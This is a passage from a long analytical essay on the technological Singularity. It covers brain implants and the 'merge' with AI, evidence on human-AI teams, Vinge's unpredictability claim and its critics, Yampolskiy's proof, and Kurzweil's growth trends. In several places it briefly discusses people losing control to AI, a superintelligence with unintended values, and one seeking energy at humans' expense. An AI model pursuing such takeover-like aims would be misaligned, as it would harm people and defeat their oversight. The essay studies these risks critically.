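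Doctors also don't know how safe implants are over decades. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies are small, some count the same patients, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. Someone with paralysis may reasonably accept that uncertainty to be able to speak, but a healthy office worker would face the same operation for much less benefit.

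Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes an industry moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials. This is progress, but Neuralink needed eight years to reach its first patient and almost three more to get approval for a pivotal trial, while AI companies now release new models every few months. Software can improve an implant after surgery, and Neuralink used it to compensate when many of Arbaugh's electrode threads slipped out of place, but replacing a faulty wire or an outdated chip requires another operation.

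### Whether a faster connection would make people faster

Better devices may not remove the bottleneck, because much of it could be in the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, collects measurements of how quickly people make choices that others can observe. A skilled typist produces about 10 bits per second, a speaker about 13, and a champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in about 12 while inspecting it. The senses gather around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested he could use a telephone instead.

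Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) got a somewhat higher estimate. They found that speakers of all 17 languages they compared convey about 39 bits per second, which is still far less than computers exchange. Their estimate is higher mainly because they allowed less for what a listener can guess from context. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object more fundamentally that the brain also controls posture and movement, at much higher rates and without conscious thought. An implant might tap some of that capacity, but nobody has shown that a person can use the circuits that control posture for a task like writing a report.

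A faster connection would save people only the time they spend communicating, so Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it does for the speed of cures. If a manager spends a fifth of the day reading, typing and talking, making all of that instantaneous would speed up the work by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. That is far below the tenfold to hundredfold speed that Amodei imagines for AI.

Kurzweil can answer that the computers connected to the brain would do much of the thinking. That would avoid the limit, but it makes the second premise more doubtful, because the human part contributes less as the machine part gets faster.

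### What the human part adds

Chess gave an early test of the second premise. Vinge had hoped that his proposed teams of humans and computers would play better than either could alone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to the computer Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in a match where each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers had cancelled out much of his advantage.

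Advocates of human-machine teams still cite a 2005 online chess tournament. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers could matter more than skill at chess. The advantage did not last, and in 2017 a program playing without human help won a similar event. Players in official correspondence chess may still use computers, and nearly all the games in its world championship finals now end in draws.

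The teams were stronger than either partner alone, as Vinge predicted, but only for a decade or two. The human partner no longer added anything once programs made so few mistakes that people could rarely correct them.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose that an AI gives the right answer with probability a. Its human partner wrongly overrules a share x of its right answers and corrects a share y of its wrong ones. The team is then right with probability

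a(1 − x) + (1 − a)y

and this is higher than a only if

y / x > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a person who revises its answers must be at least nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. The ratio rises to 99 if the AI is right 99 percent of the time.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the premise across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. It tended to fall short of that standard when people had to make decisions. It did significantly better when they had to create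 something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so that finding is less certain.

In two of the experiments, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, so the formula sets the same standard of 2.7 for its human partner. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The bird experts met the standard because they knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

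Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, but later studies found the same problem with stronger models. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a larger trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), nearly 1,300 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent.

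Some of the failure in the second trial occurred because participants left out symptoms or did not follow a correct suggestion. This is the best evidence in these studies for connecting people more closely to AI, since a closer connection might pass on what a patient forgets to type. But a model that asked better questions could solve the same problem without surgery.

AI can still make people much more productive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, and found that individuals with AI did as well as teams of two without it. But the experiment did not measure how well the AI would have done alone, which is the comparison needed to judge whether people can keep pace with it.

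Advocates of merging sometimes reply that people will contribute goals instead of answers. In notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased a suggestion by David Brin that computers could form an extra layer of the brain and supply processing power, while the organic part supplied "desire, setting goals and aims". This division of labour suits a slow brain, because choosing an aim takes few bits. It also gives people a role that does not require them to be better than machines at anything. But a person can already state a goal by speaking. The hard part is checking that a much faster machine is pursuing the goal the person meant, and a human partner limited to 10 bits per second could inspect very little of the machine's work.

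### Whether the combination would be safe

Vinge could not show that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than AI, and one of his informal reviewers pointed out that improving individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person "with a kernel based on fang and talon". In 2010 he still thought that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, though gradual amplification might be.

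A related weakness in Altman's argument is that joining two parties prevents conflict only if they then want the same things, and a physical connection does not give them shared aims. Hudson (2017) replied that Altman assumes the machines "will want to bring us with them". As evidence that the merge had already begun, Altman said that people take instructions from their phones and that he had become addicted to the internet. If that counts as merging, people can merge with a machine and still lose control to it. Merged people could also go to war with each other or with those who had refused to merge.

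Whether merging would let people keep pace also depends on which technology arrives first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machine intelligence would probably reach superhuman levels before brain implants did. He pointed out that healthy people can get most of an implant's benefits from devices outside the body, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. The eyes already take in millions of bits per second, and making sense of that data is the slow step. He also doubted that a computer could simply download someone's thoughts, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

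In 2008, Yudkowsky answered Vinge's claim about the easier road. Building a jumbo jet from scratch is hard, he wrote, but easier than enlarging a living bird in stages to a jumbo jet's size and speed without killing it. Vinge's reasoning holds for small improvements, where a working brain is a great advantage, but Yudkowsky's fits large ones better because every stage has to leave the patient alive and sane.

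Vinge moved partway toward this view. He wrote in his 2010 notes that machines and networks have "a lot more headroom" than people. He still thought enhanced humans could keep up with early events and perhaps influence them, a more modest hope than keeping pace indefinitely. Altman wrote in 2025, as TechRadar quotes him, that "the merge happens slowly". A slow merger gives people time to notice mistakes, but it protects them from a faster AI only if something else holds the AI back.

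### What a successful merger would have to demonstrate

A fair test would give the same tasks, time and money to healthy volunteers with the best ordinary tools, similar volunteers with implants, and the AI alone. The implant group would have to beat the group with ordinary tools to show that the implants helped, and beat the AI to show that people had kept pace. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, since a human-machine team that wins one year may lose the next, as happened in chess.

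Showing that merging is safe would require separate evidence. The volunteers would have to notice when the AI steered them towards something they did not want, overrule it, and disconnect without lasting harm. Long-term records would have to show that the implants keep working and that patients can replace them safely. The worry about a sinister elite would also remain unless most people could afford the technology or those without it were no worse off.

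The current trials don't allow even the first of these comparisons, because Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics are testing their implants on people with paralysis or speech loss.

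## The claim that life after the Singularity cannot be predicted

Vinge hoped that enhanced humans could at least follow the early events of the Singularity. Everyone else, he thought, faced an "opaque wall". Writers who repeat this claim mean at least three different things by it:

1. Unforeseeable events: nobody today can say which events will occur after the Singularity.
2. Incomprehensible minds: nobody today can understand the minds that will cause those events.
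3. Total ignorance: nobody today can know anything useful about the period at all.

The weak version of the unpredictability claim is that some events after the Singularity cannot be foreseen, and the strong version is that nothing about that period can be known. People often argue for a weaker version and then wrongly infer the strong one. A meteorologist cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on 1 July 2040, but can say that July will be warmer than January. Hal Finney, a programmer, made a similar point about minds in 1998. Butterflies fly away from people and lice live on them. Neither insect has any idea what a person is, but each can deal with the small part of human behaviour that matters to it.

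Events can also be unforeseeable for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* compares the Singularity to what the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called singular points, where a tiny cause determines which of several very different outcomes occurs. For example, an imperceptible push can determine which of two valleys someone balanced on a watershed ends up in. Vinge likewise compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can start and nobody quite knows how to guide. But an observer of the watershed still knows that there are only two valleys, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that we can know nothing about the outcome.

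### Vinge's argument from animals

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, told his audience that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The reasoning behind this remark has three steps:

1. The Singularity will produce minds as far above humans as humans are above other animals.
2. Animals cannot understand or foresee what humans do.
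3. Humans will therefore be unable to understand or foresee what those minds do.

How unpredictable life after the Singularity would be depends on which past change it resembles. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, also considered the printing press, agriculture and fire, and decided that the rise of humankind among the animals was perhaps the closest match. A farmer from 1400 could not have foreseen what printing would lead to, but could have understood most of it once someone explained it. If the Singularity is more like the rise of humankind, people today might not understand its results even with an explanation, just as a flatworm could not understand opera.

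Vinge did not think speed alone would put machines beyond human understanding. He used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that runs very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different kind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

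Vinge's account of strong superhumanity contains a better argument than the comparison with animals. Such minds could copy and merge parts of themselves over fast connections, and grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on. Vinge thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit them, because those ideas assume separate minds that stay the same and communicate slowly.

Suppose that a mind splits into a thousand copies in the morning, one copy breaks a promise at noon, and all the copies merge again in the evening. It is unclear who broke the promise, whether the merged mind deserves the blame, or how many votes the copies should have had at noon. Morality and law both rely on counting persons, and in this case the number of persons changes during the day.

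This argument is stronger because it identifies which concepts would fail and why. It is also narrower, since a mind that can split and merge still needs energy and cannot send a signal faster than light. Philosophers such as Parfit have also reasoned about copied people for decades, so unenhanced humans can think about the subject, though it is difficult.

Vinge himself described a post-Singularity world in a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies in the 1998 debate. He compared this world to bacteria, which pass genes to one another across very different types, and to business corporations, whose knowledge can outlast their failure. He imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that join for hard problems and break up afterwards, and in which the losers of a competition continue to take part. He introduced this as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added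 a smiley. His ability to write such an essay suggests that humans can understand more about a post-Singularity world than a flatworm can about opera.

### The 1998 debate

The most thorough criticism came from people who mostly expected superhuman machines to arrive. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to all of them. Anyone could then join two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but were not among the thirteen. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the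 comments in a transhumanist anthology.

Vinge noticed that the commentators in this debate objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas most people he had talked to doubted that a machine could ever equal a human.

In 1998, Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, separated three ideas that people combined under the word "Singularity". "Verticality" means that technological progress will become extremely fast, "superintelligence" means that machines will far surpass people, and "unpredictability" means that nobody can foresee what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom was not at all sure about unpredictability, and he regretted that some people had made it part of the definition.

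Bostrom (1997) pointed out on a mailing list that if the Singularity is defined as the point beyond which prediction is meaningless, then whether it happens depends on the observer. Even if machines transformed the world at enormous speed, there would have been no Singularity for someone who had managed to predict something about it.

Bostrom's main objection was practical. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well. Let P(good | A) be the probability of a good outcome if people choose policy A, and P(good | B) the probability if they choose B. Choosing A for the sake of the outcome makes sense only if

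P(good | A) > P(good | B)

and a person in total ignorance can never have grounds for believing this about any two policies. Safety research and recklessness would look equally promising.

This objection shows that total ignorance of the future would be very inconvenient, but that is no evidence against it. Bostrom himself later acknowledged this in *The Future of Humanity*, writing that needing a realistic picture of the future does not mean people can have one. The objection does show that hardly anyone consistently believes in total ignorance. Vinge, for example, wrote that humans are free to set the "initial conditions" of the Singularity and can make it less hostile. That advice is useless unless people can foresee at least some effects of their actions.

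Bostrom also offered counterexamples. He predicted that a superintelligence would send out colonising machines in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economics to explain part of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was to predict the future from values, in the following steps:

1. Humans will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
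2. A superintelligence will keep its most basic values.
3. Its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values.
4. Anyone who knows the values of its creators can therefore predict roughly what the world will become.

The colonisation forecast is plausible because more matter and energy would help with almost any aim. But astronomers have seen no sign of another civilisation expanding in this way, so either no superintelligence has arisen within reach or not all of them expand. The argument from values assumes that the creators give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might give it the wrong values by accident, but he considered this a serious mistake, not the likely result. His example was a superintelligence that turns the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. In *Superintelligence*,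 however, he treated the difficulty of giving a machine the intended values as a central danger. If developers cannot do this reliably, knowing their values is much less useful for predicting what will happen.

He also recognised that, even if he was right, people might know that the machines will maximise pleasure and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter does that, or to imagine how it would feel. They could then predict the future in outline but still find it as strange as a goldfish finds human life.

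The physicist Michael Nielsen thought the debate set too high a standard for prediction. Predicting something only means giving some possibilities a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Physics lets people make this kind of prediction about any future by ruling out some possibilities. If faster-than-light signals are impossible, they will be impossible for a superintelligence too. Computer scientists have also proved that no efficient method exists for certain problems, so a superintelligence could solve only small cases of them.

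Vinge accepted that these were good examples of unattainable goals, but they leave open nearly everything people most want to know. No one can work out from a law of physics whether there will be governments or whether the machines will be kind, and Nielsen himself was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions.

**Hanson on language.** Hanson attacked the comparison with animals directly. It depends on a ladder of intelligence on which a creature cannot understand anything far above it. Hanson argued that the important division is between minds that can think abstractly and minds that cannot:

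1. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, and not because it is a certain distance below them.
2. Humans have general language, along with theories of logic and computation that can describe many kinds of mind.
3. Whether one mind can understand another in general terms depends mainly on this ability and on how much it knows about minds.
4. Humans can therefore understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own.

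Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a related point about computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thought a superintelligence would differ from a person as a new computer differs from an old one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

The condition about time is hard to meet, because a person who followed a calculation at one step per second would need about 32,000 years for a trillion steps, which a modern AI chip completes in less than a second. Hanson answered that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. People also seldom need to follow every step, because a good explanation can replace billions of them.

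Chess provides some recent evidence for Hanson's view. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its inner workings for ideas that do not appear in human games. They showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on new positions that involved the same ideas. People can therefore learn some of the ideas a superhuman system uses. But the researchers selected ideas that were teachable, so the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's play people could not learn.

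**Sandberg on the end of inquiry.** Broderick passed on Sandberg's warning that people stop asking questions about the Singularity. Sandberg complained that they end discussions by saying nobody can predict what follows, just as religious believers do by calling something the will of God. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse the period, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

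The complaint does not refute Vinge, because a claim can discourage research and still be true. It does give a reason to demand strong evidence before accepting the claim, since people who wrongly believe they can know nothing will never find out they were wrong. Sandberg (2009) follows his own advice in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He lists nine meanings of the term "singularity", one of which is a "prediction horizon", then sets that meaning aside and compares mathematical models of growth. He values the models more for showing how changes in the assumptions affect the result than for their forecasts.

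### How far Vinge retreated

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence seems a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second statement is much milder than the claim that an opaque wall hides the future, because it only compares future progress with past advances and leaves open how much anyone can know.

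Vinge had not entirely given up the stronger claim. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but said that his intuition still favoured unknowability. He had also come to find a more moderate view plausible. People are aware of only a small part of what goes on in their own minds, and the same might be true of a superhuman. Its conscious part might think much like a person, but with an extraordinarily good intuition that drew on vast amounts of unconscious work. Humans could then talk with it, although neither they nor the superhuman could fully explain where its ideas came from.

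Hanson had asked him to rebuke his fans. He did not, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans. He thought such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were gradual.

Hanson accepted most of the new wording and objected instead to the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to imagine. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine, but Hanson thought Vinge had not justified this. By the end of the discussion, Hanson had concluded that Vinge's concept meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

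Vinge's later talks use both the milder and the stronger version of the claim. In 2005 he described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which matches the milder wording. Two years later he compared people to flatworms and added that this makes long-term planning impractical almost by definition if a Singularity is coming.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

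In 1998 Yudkowsky held the strong version more firmly than Vinge did. He answered the question of what life will be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later he had a more precise view, which he illustrated with chess.

A weak player who faces a world champion cannot predict the champion's moves. Anyone who could always do so would be able to play equally well, by working out what the champion would do and doing it. The weak player can still predict the result with great confidence. The rating system used in chess does this without looking at a single move. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

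E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the gap in skill between two chess players grows, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves but easier to predict who will win. Writers on the website Arbital called this "Vingean uncertainty" and used it to reject the idea that we can know nothing about a smarter agent. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes their definition in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and adds that Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position as the weaker player. They knew their machine would try to win, but not which moves it would choose.

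The chess example works because everyone knows what a chess player wants and what counts as winning. The corresponding prediction about a superintelligence is that it will get what it wants, which helps only someone who knows what that is. Arbital gives a partial answer with the example of explorers who find an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that it moved energy around efficiently, even if they had no idea why. Energy is useful for nearly every purpose, so people can predict that a superintelligence will seek it, but not whether it will leave any for humans.

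Chess also has fixed and complete rules. In the real world, a more knowledgeable opponent may use facts the other side has never heard of. A medieval engineer who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not have realised that it would cool a room, because he did not know how the temperature of a gas changes when it expands. A patient teacher could have taught him this, as Hanson would expect, but he could not have predicted the machine beforehand.

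### What Yampolskiy's argument proves

Yampolskiy turned the point about moves into a short proof. His conclusion is that no person can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if that person knows the system's final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
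3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that at least some of a superintelligence's decisions must be unpredictable, but not that most are. Anyone can predict how a superintelligence will answer a child who asks what two plus two is, assuming it wants to be helpful. Yampolskiy says that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

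The second and third steps also need assumptions about time and tools. A person with a complete copy of the program, a pencil and unlimited patience could work out every decision by hand without being intelligent in any useful sense, but would finish long after the machine had acted. To exclude this case, the proof has to require predictions that arrive in time. It also has to be limited to unaided people, because an engineer who runs a second copy of the same software, with the same inputs and random numbers, can learn exactly what the first copy will do without understanding why.

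Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem in support, which states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to simple programs as much as to intelligent ones, and it does not prevent anyone from proving what one particular program will do. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some of these systems cannot be predicted cell by cell without running them, yet follow simpler laws on a larger scale. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas in a tank without tracking individual molecules.

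Yampolskiy concludes from his proof that AI can never be completely safe, although people can make it safer. This goes beyond what he has proved. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move, but its users can be sure that the move will be legal, because a separate part of the program rejects illegal ones. A guarantee can therefore depend on limiting what a system may do, without predicting what it will do. This is harder outside chess because nobody has written a complete list of harmful actions, and a system smarter than its designers might find one that they forgot.

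### Kurzweil on the other side of the wall

Kurzweil describes the period after 2045 more confidently than Vinge or his critics do. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that machine intelligence will become billions of times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and will then turn matter into computers until the universe "wakes up". He accepts Vinge's comparison with an event horizon but answers that physicists have worked out a great deal about what happens inside a black hole. He thinks people can reason about life after the Singularity in the same way.

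Two other beliefs support his confidence. One is that growth trends continue smoothly through the Singularity. The LessWrong Wiki describes this approach as projecting the growth of technology forwards to imagine what will follow, which Vinge considered impossible. The other is that people will merge with the machines, so the new civilisation will still be human and want recognisably human things. If machines replace people instead, this second reason no longer applies.

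Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are also better grounded than others. Physics limits how much computing a kilogram of matter can do, and a forecast based on that limit would apply to any civilisation. But the limit cannot be used to predict what people will choose to do with the computers. Kurzweil misjudged the screens people would be using eight years after he wrote, and he has no better evidence about tastes and customs in 2100.

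His most distant forecasts may therefore be more reliable than the nearer ones. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes Bostrom's comparison with a traveller. It may be hard to guess where she will be after one hour, but everyone knows where she will be after five. He thought the very long-term future might also be fairly easy to predict. That is little help to people who want to know what will happen to them, because they would live in the nearer period, which is harder to predict.

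### Vinge's warning signs in 2026

Vinge thought that people could see the Singularity approaching even if they could not predict what would follow it. His 1993 paper lists signs to expect beforehand, and he added others in 1998. He also described what would happen if the Singularity was not coming, which makes the list a fairer test than most.

**Automation of higher-level work.** Vinge expected machines to take over more and more skilled jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work and lasting technological unemployment set in. The takeover of skilled jobs is clearly under way. In 1993 he cited programs that spared people the drudgery of algebra and engineering drawing. By 2026 AI was settling open questions in mathematics and diagnosing difficult simulated cases better than physicians.

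The evidence of unemployment is much weaker. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. This could be the beginning of what Vinge described, but the finding covers only one age group, and employers had other reasons to hire less, such as higher interest rates.

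In 1998 Vinge added that the most effective research organisations would stop being short of scientists and engineers. This had not clearly happened. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each, which a company would be unlikely to do if machines could replace them. The growing backlogs in the Google survey also suggest that the shortage had not ended.

**Faster spread of ideas.** Vinge recalled that his radical ideas once took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 seemed to take about eighteen months. He expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace. It has, and Altman titled a 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. This is weak evidence, because the internet spreads false ideas quickly too.

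Vinge thought that other artists would come to share science-fiction writers' difficulty in imagining life after the Singularity. He had met comic-book writers who wondered how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any spectacle. Image and video generators have since made spectacle easy to produce, as they feared. But novelists have still written about life after the Singularity. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), which Vinge recommended in a talk that year, follows a family through the Singularity and into its aftermath.

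**Biological methods in software.** The most successful item on the list dates from 1998. Vinge expected large software systems to collapse under their own complexity if engineers continued to design every detail. He thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. Neural networks began to dominate AI around 2012, within his range. Developers train them on data instead of writing their rules by hand, then study the results much as biologists study an organism. A 2025 Anthropic paper about one of the company's models is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

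In 1993 Vinge described signs that would suggest the Singularity was not going to happen, and most of them have not appeared. One was that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but mainly because faster chips overheated, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors at once. Another sign was that giant software projects would fail so badly that demand for better hardware would disappear. Instead, AI companies have bought advanced chips as fast as manufacturers could supply them.

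One of his signs of failure would not have shown much even if it had appeared. "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" was his half-serious name for the possibility that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Suppose that this is true, and that hardware power H doubles every T years:

effectiveness = c × log H

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

effectiveness = c × log H₀ + (c × log 2 / T) × t

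Under a logarithmic law, software effectiveness would rise by the same amount every year for as long as the hardware kept doubling. Such a law would slow progress without causing the collapse that Vinge associated with it.

The signs fit a Singularity better in 2026 than in 1993, but most of them also fit a powerful technology that stops well short of one. Automation, fast-moving ideas and cheap images would accompany any great improvement in computing. The absence of signs of failure is evidence against one alternative, in which software never makes use of better hardware, but it leaves open others, such as experiments and institutions slowing progress.

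Vinge also warned in 2005 that a sudden transition might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". If he was right, people could find none of the signs on his list and still be only days away from the Singularity.

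## The argument that growth trends make the Singularity inevitable

Vinge looked for signs of the Singularity in jobs, culture and software. Kurzweil relies on the growth of technology itself, which he thinks has followed one pattern for so long that people can be sure where it leads. Kurzweil set out this pattern, the Law of Accelerating Returns, in 2001 roughly as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. Engineers, for example, design new computers on existing computers.
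2. Each stage therefore comes sooner than the one before, and the power of the methods grows exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any single technology follows an S-curve, meaning that its growth starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit.
5. When one technology nears its limit, a new one takes over.
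6. Technology as a whole therefore keeps growing at least exponentially until it nears the physical limits of matter and energy.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits, the latest of five computing technologies. The earlier four were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

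Successive S-curves add up to exponential growth only if new technologies keep arriving on time. If one appears every 20 years, and each has ten times the performance limit of the one before, performance doubles about every six years. If the next technology takes 40 years to appear, the average growth rate falls by half, and if none appears, performance levels off.

Kurzweil's evidence that a replacement will always appear is that one has appeared four times in the history of computing. That is a short record, and he chose the field because it had kept growing. Air travel had a similar run of successes, from propellers to jets, and then stopped getting faster. The Boeing 707 cruised at more than 900 kilometres an hour in 1958, and today's airliners are no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but the airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor.

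The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and that nobody would find a 1901 calculator that was better value for money than a 2001 computer. This defends the computing data well, but does not explain why computers are a better guide to technology in general than airliners are. The 2001 essay also extends the law to "any true evolutionary process", which weakens the possible reply that it applies mainly to information technology.

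### From a measured trend to destiny

Kurzweil's claims go further and further beyond his measurements. He measured how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century, then predicted that the number would keep rising. As Fisher and Severini explain, he also traced the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and called the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world". He ended by describing the "purpose" of technological change, which cannot be inferred from measurements of computers.

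The evidence for the cosmic version is a chart of milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. If the list ends today, the gap after a milestone from ten years ago can be at most ten years, while the gap after one from a billion years ago can be hundreds of millions. Any list that includes several recent events will therefore show short gaps near the present. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since people have invented far more in the past thousand years than in the thousand before the first farms. But the slope also depends on how many recent inventions the compiler considers as important as the first living cell.

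Kurzweil's best-known figure has a similar weakness. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the rate doubles every decade. The figure seems to come from giving each decade the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years of progress. The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, so nobody could check either figure in 2100.

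Fisher and Severini describe a similar law that predates Kurzweil's. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction was doubling at a steady rate, proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams estimated that coal output doubled about every ten years. At that rate, it would have grown more than 5,000-fold between 1900 and 2024, but it rose about twelvefold.

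*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 essay that shares its title with Amodei's, describes Kurzweil's law as an attempt to prove that the Singularity is inevitable, not just likely. But a trend shows only what happened while certain conditions lasted. Chlorofluorocarbon production grew rapidly for decades until governments decided to end it. To prove that the Singularity will happen whatever people decide, Kurzweil would need to show that no decision could change the conditions behind the trend. Vinge offers a separate argument for that, based on rivalry.

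### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its current level:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x₀ × e^(kt)

However large k is, x is finite on every date. If the quantity instead grows in proportion to the square of its current level, then

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

and x becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kx₀). Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table compares the two when x₀ and k are both 1.

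| Time | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | infinite |

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Chalmers describes a speed explosion in which programs design the computers they run on. This growth is hyperbolic because the computers' speed s increases at the rate s²/4. One factor of s appears because each improvement multiplies the existing speed, and the other because the programs work faster on faster computers.

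In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) points out that the shape of such a curve also depends on the scale. Exponential growth in intelligence would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

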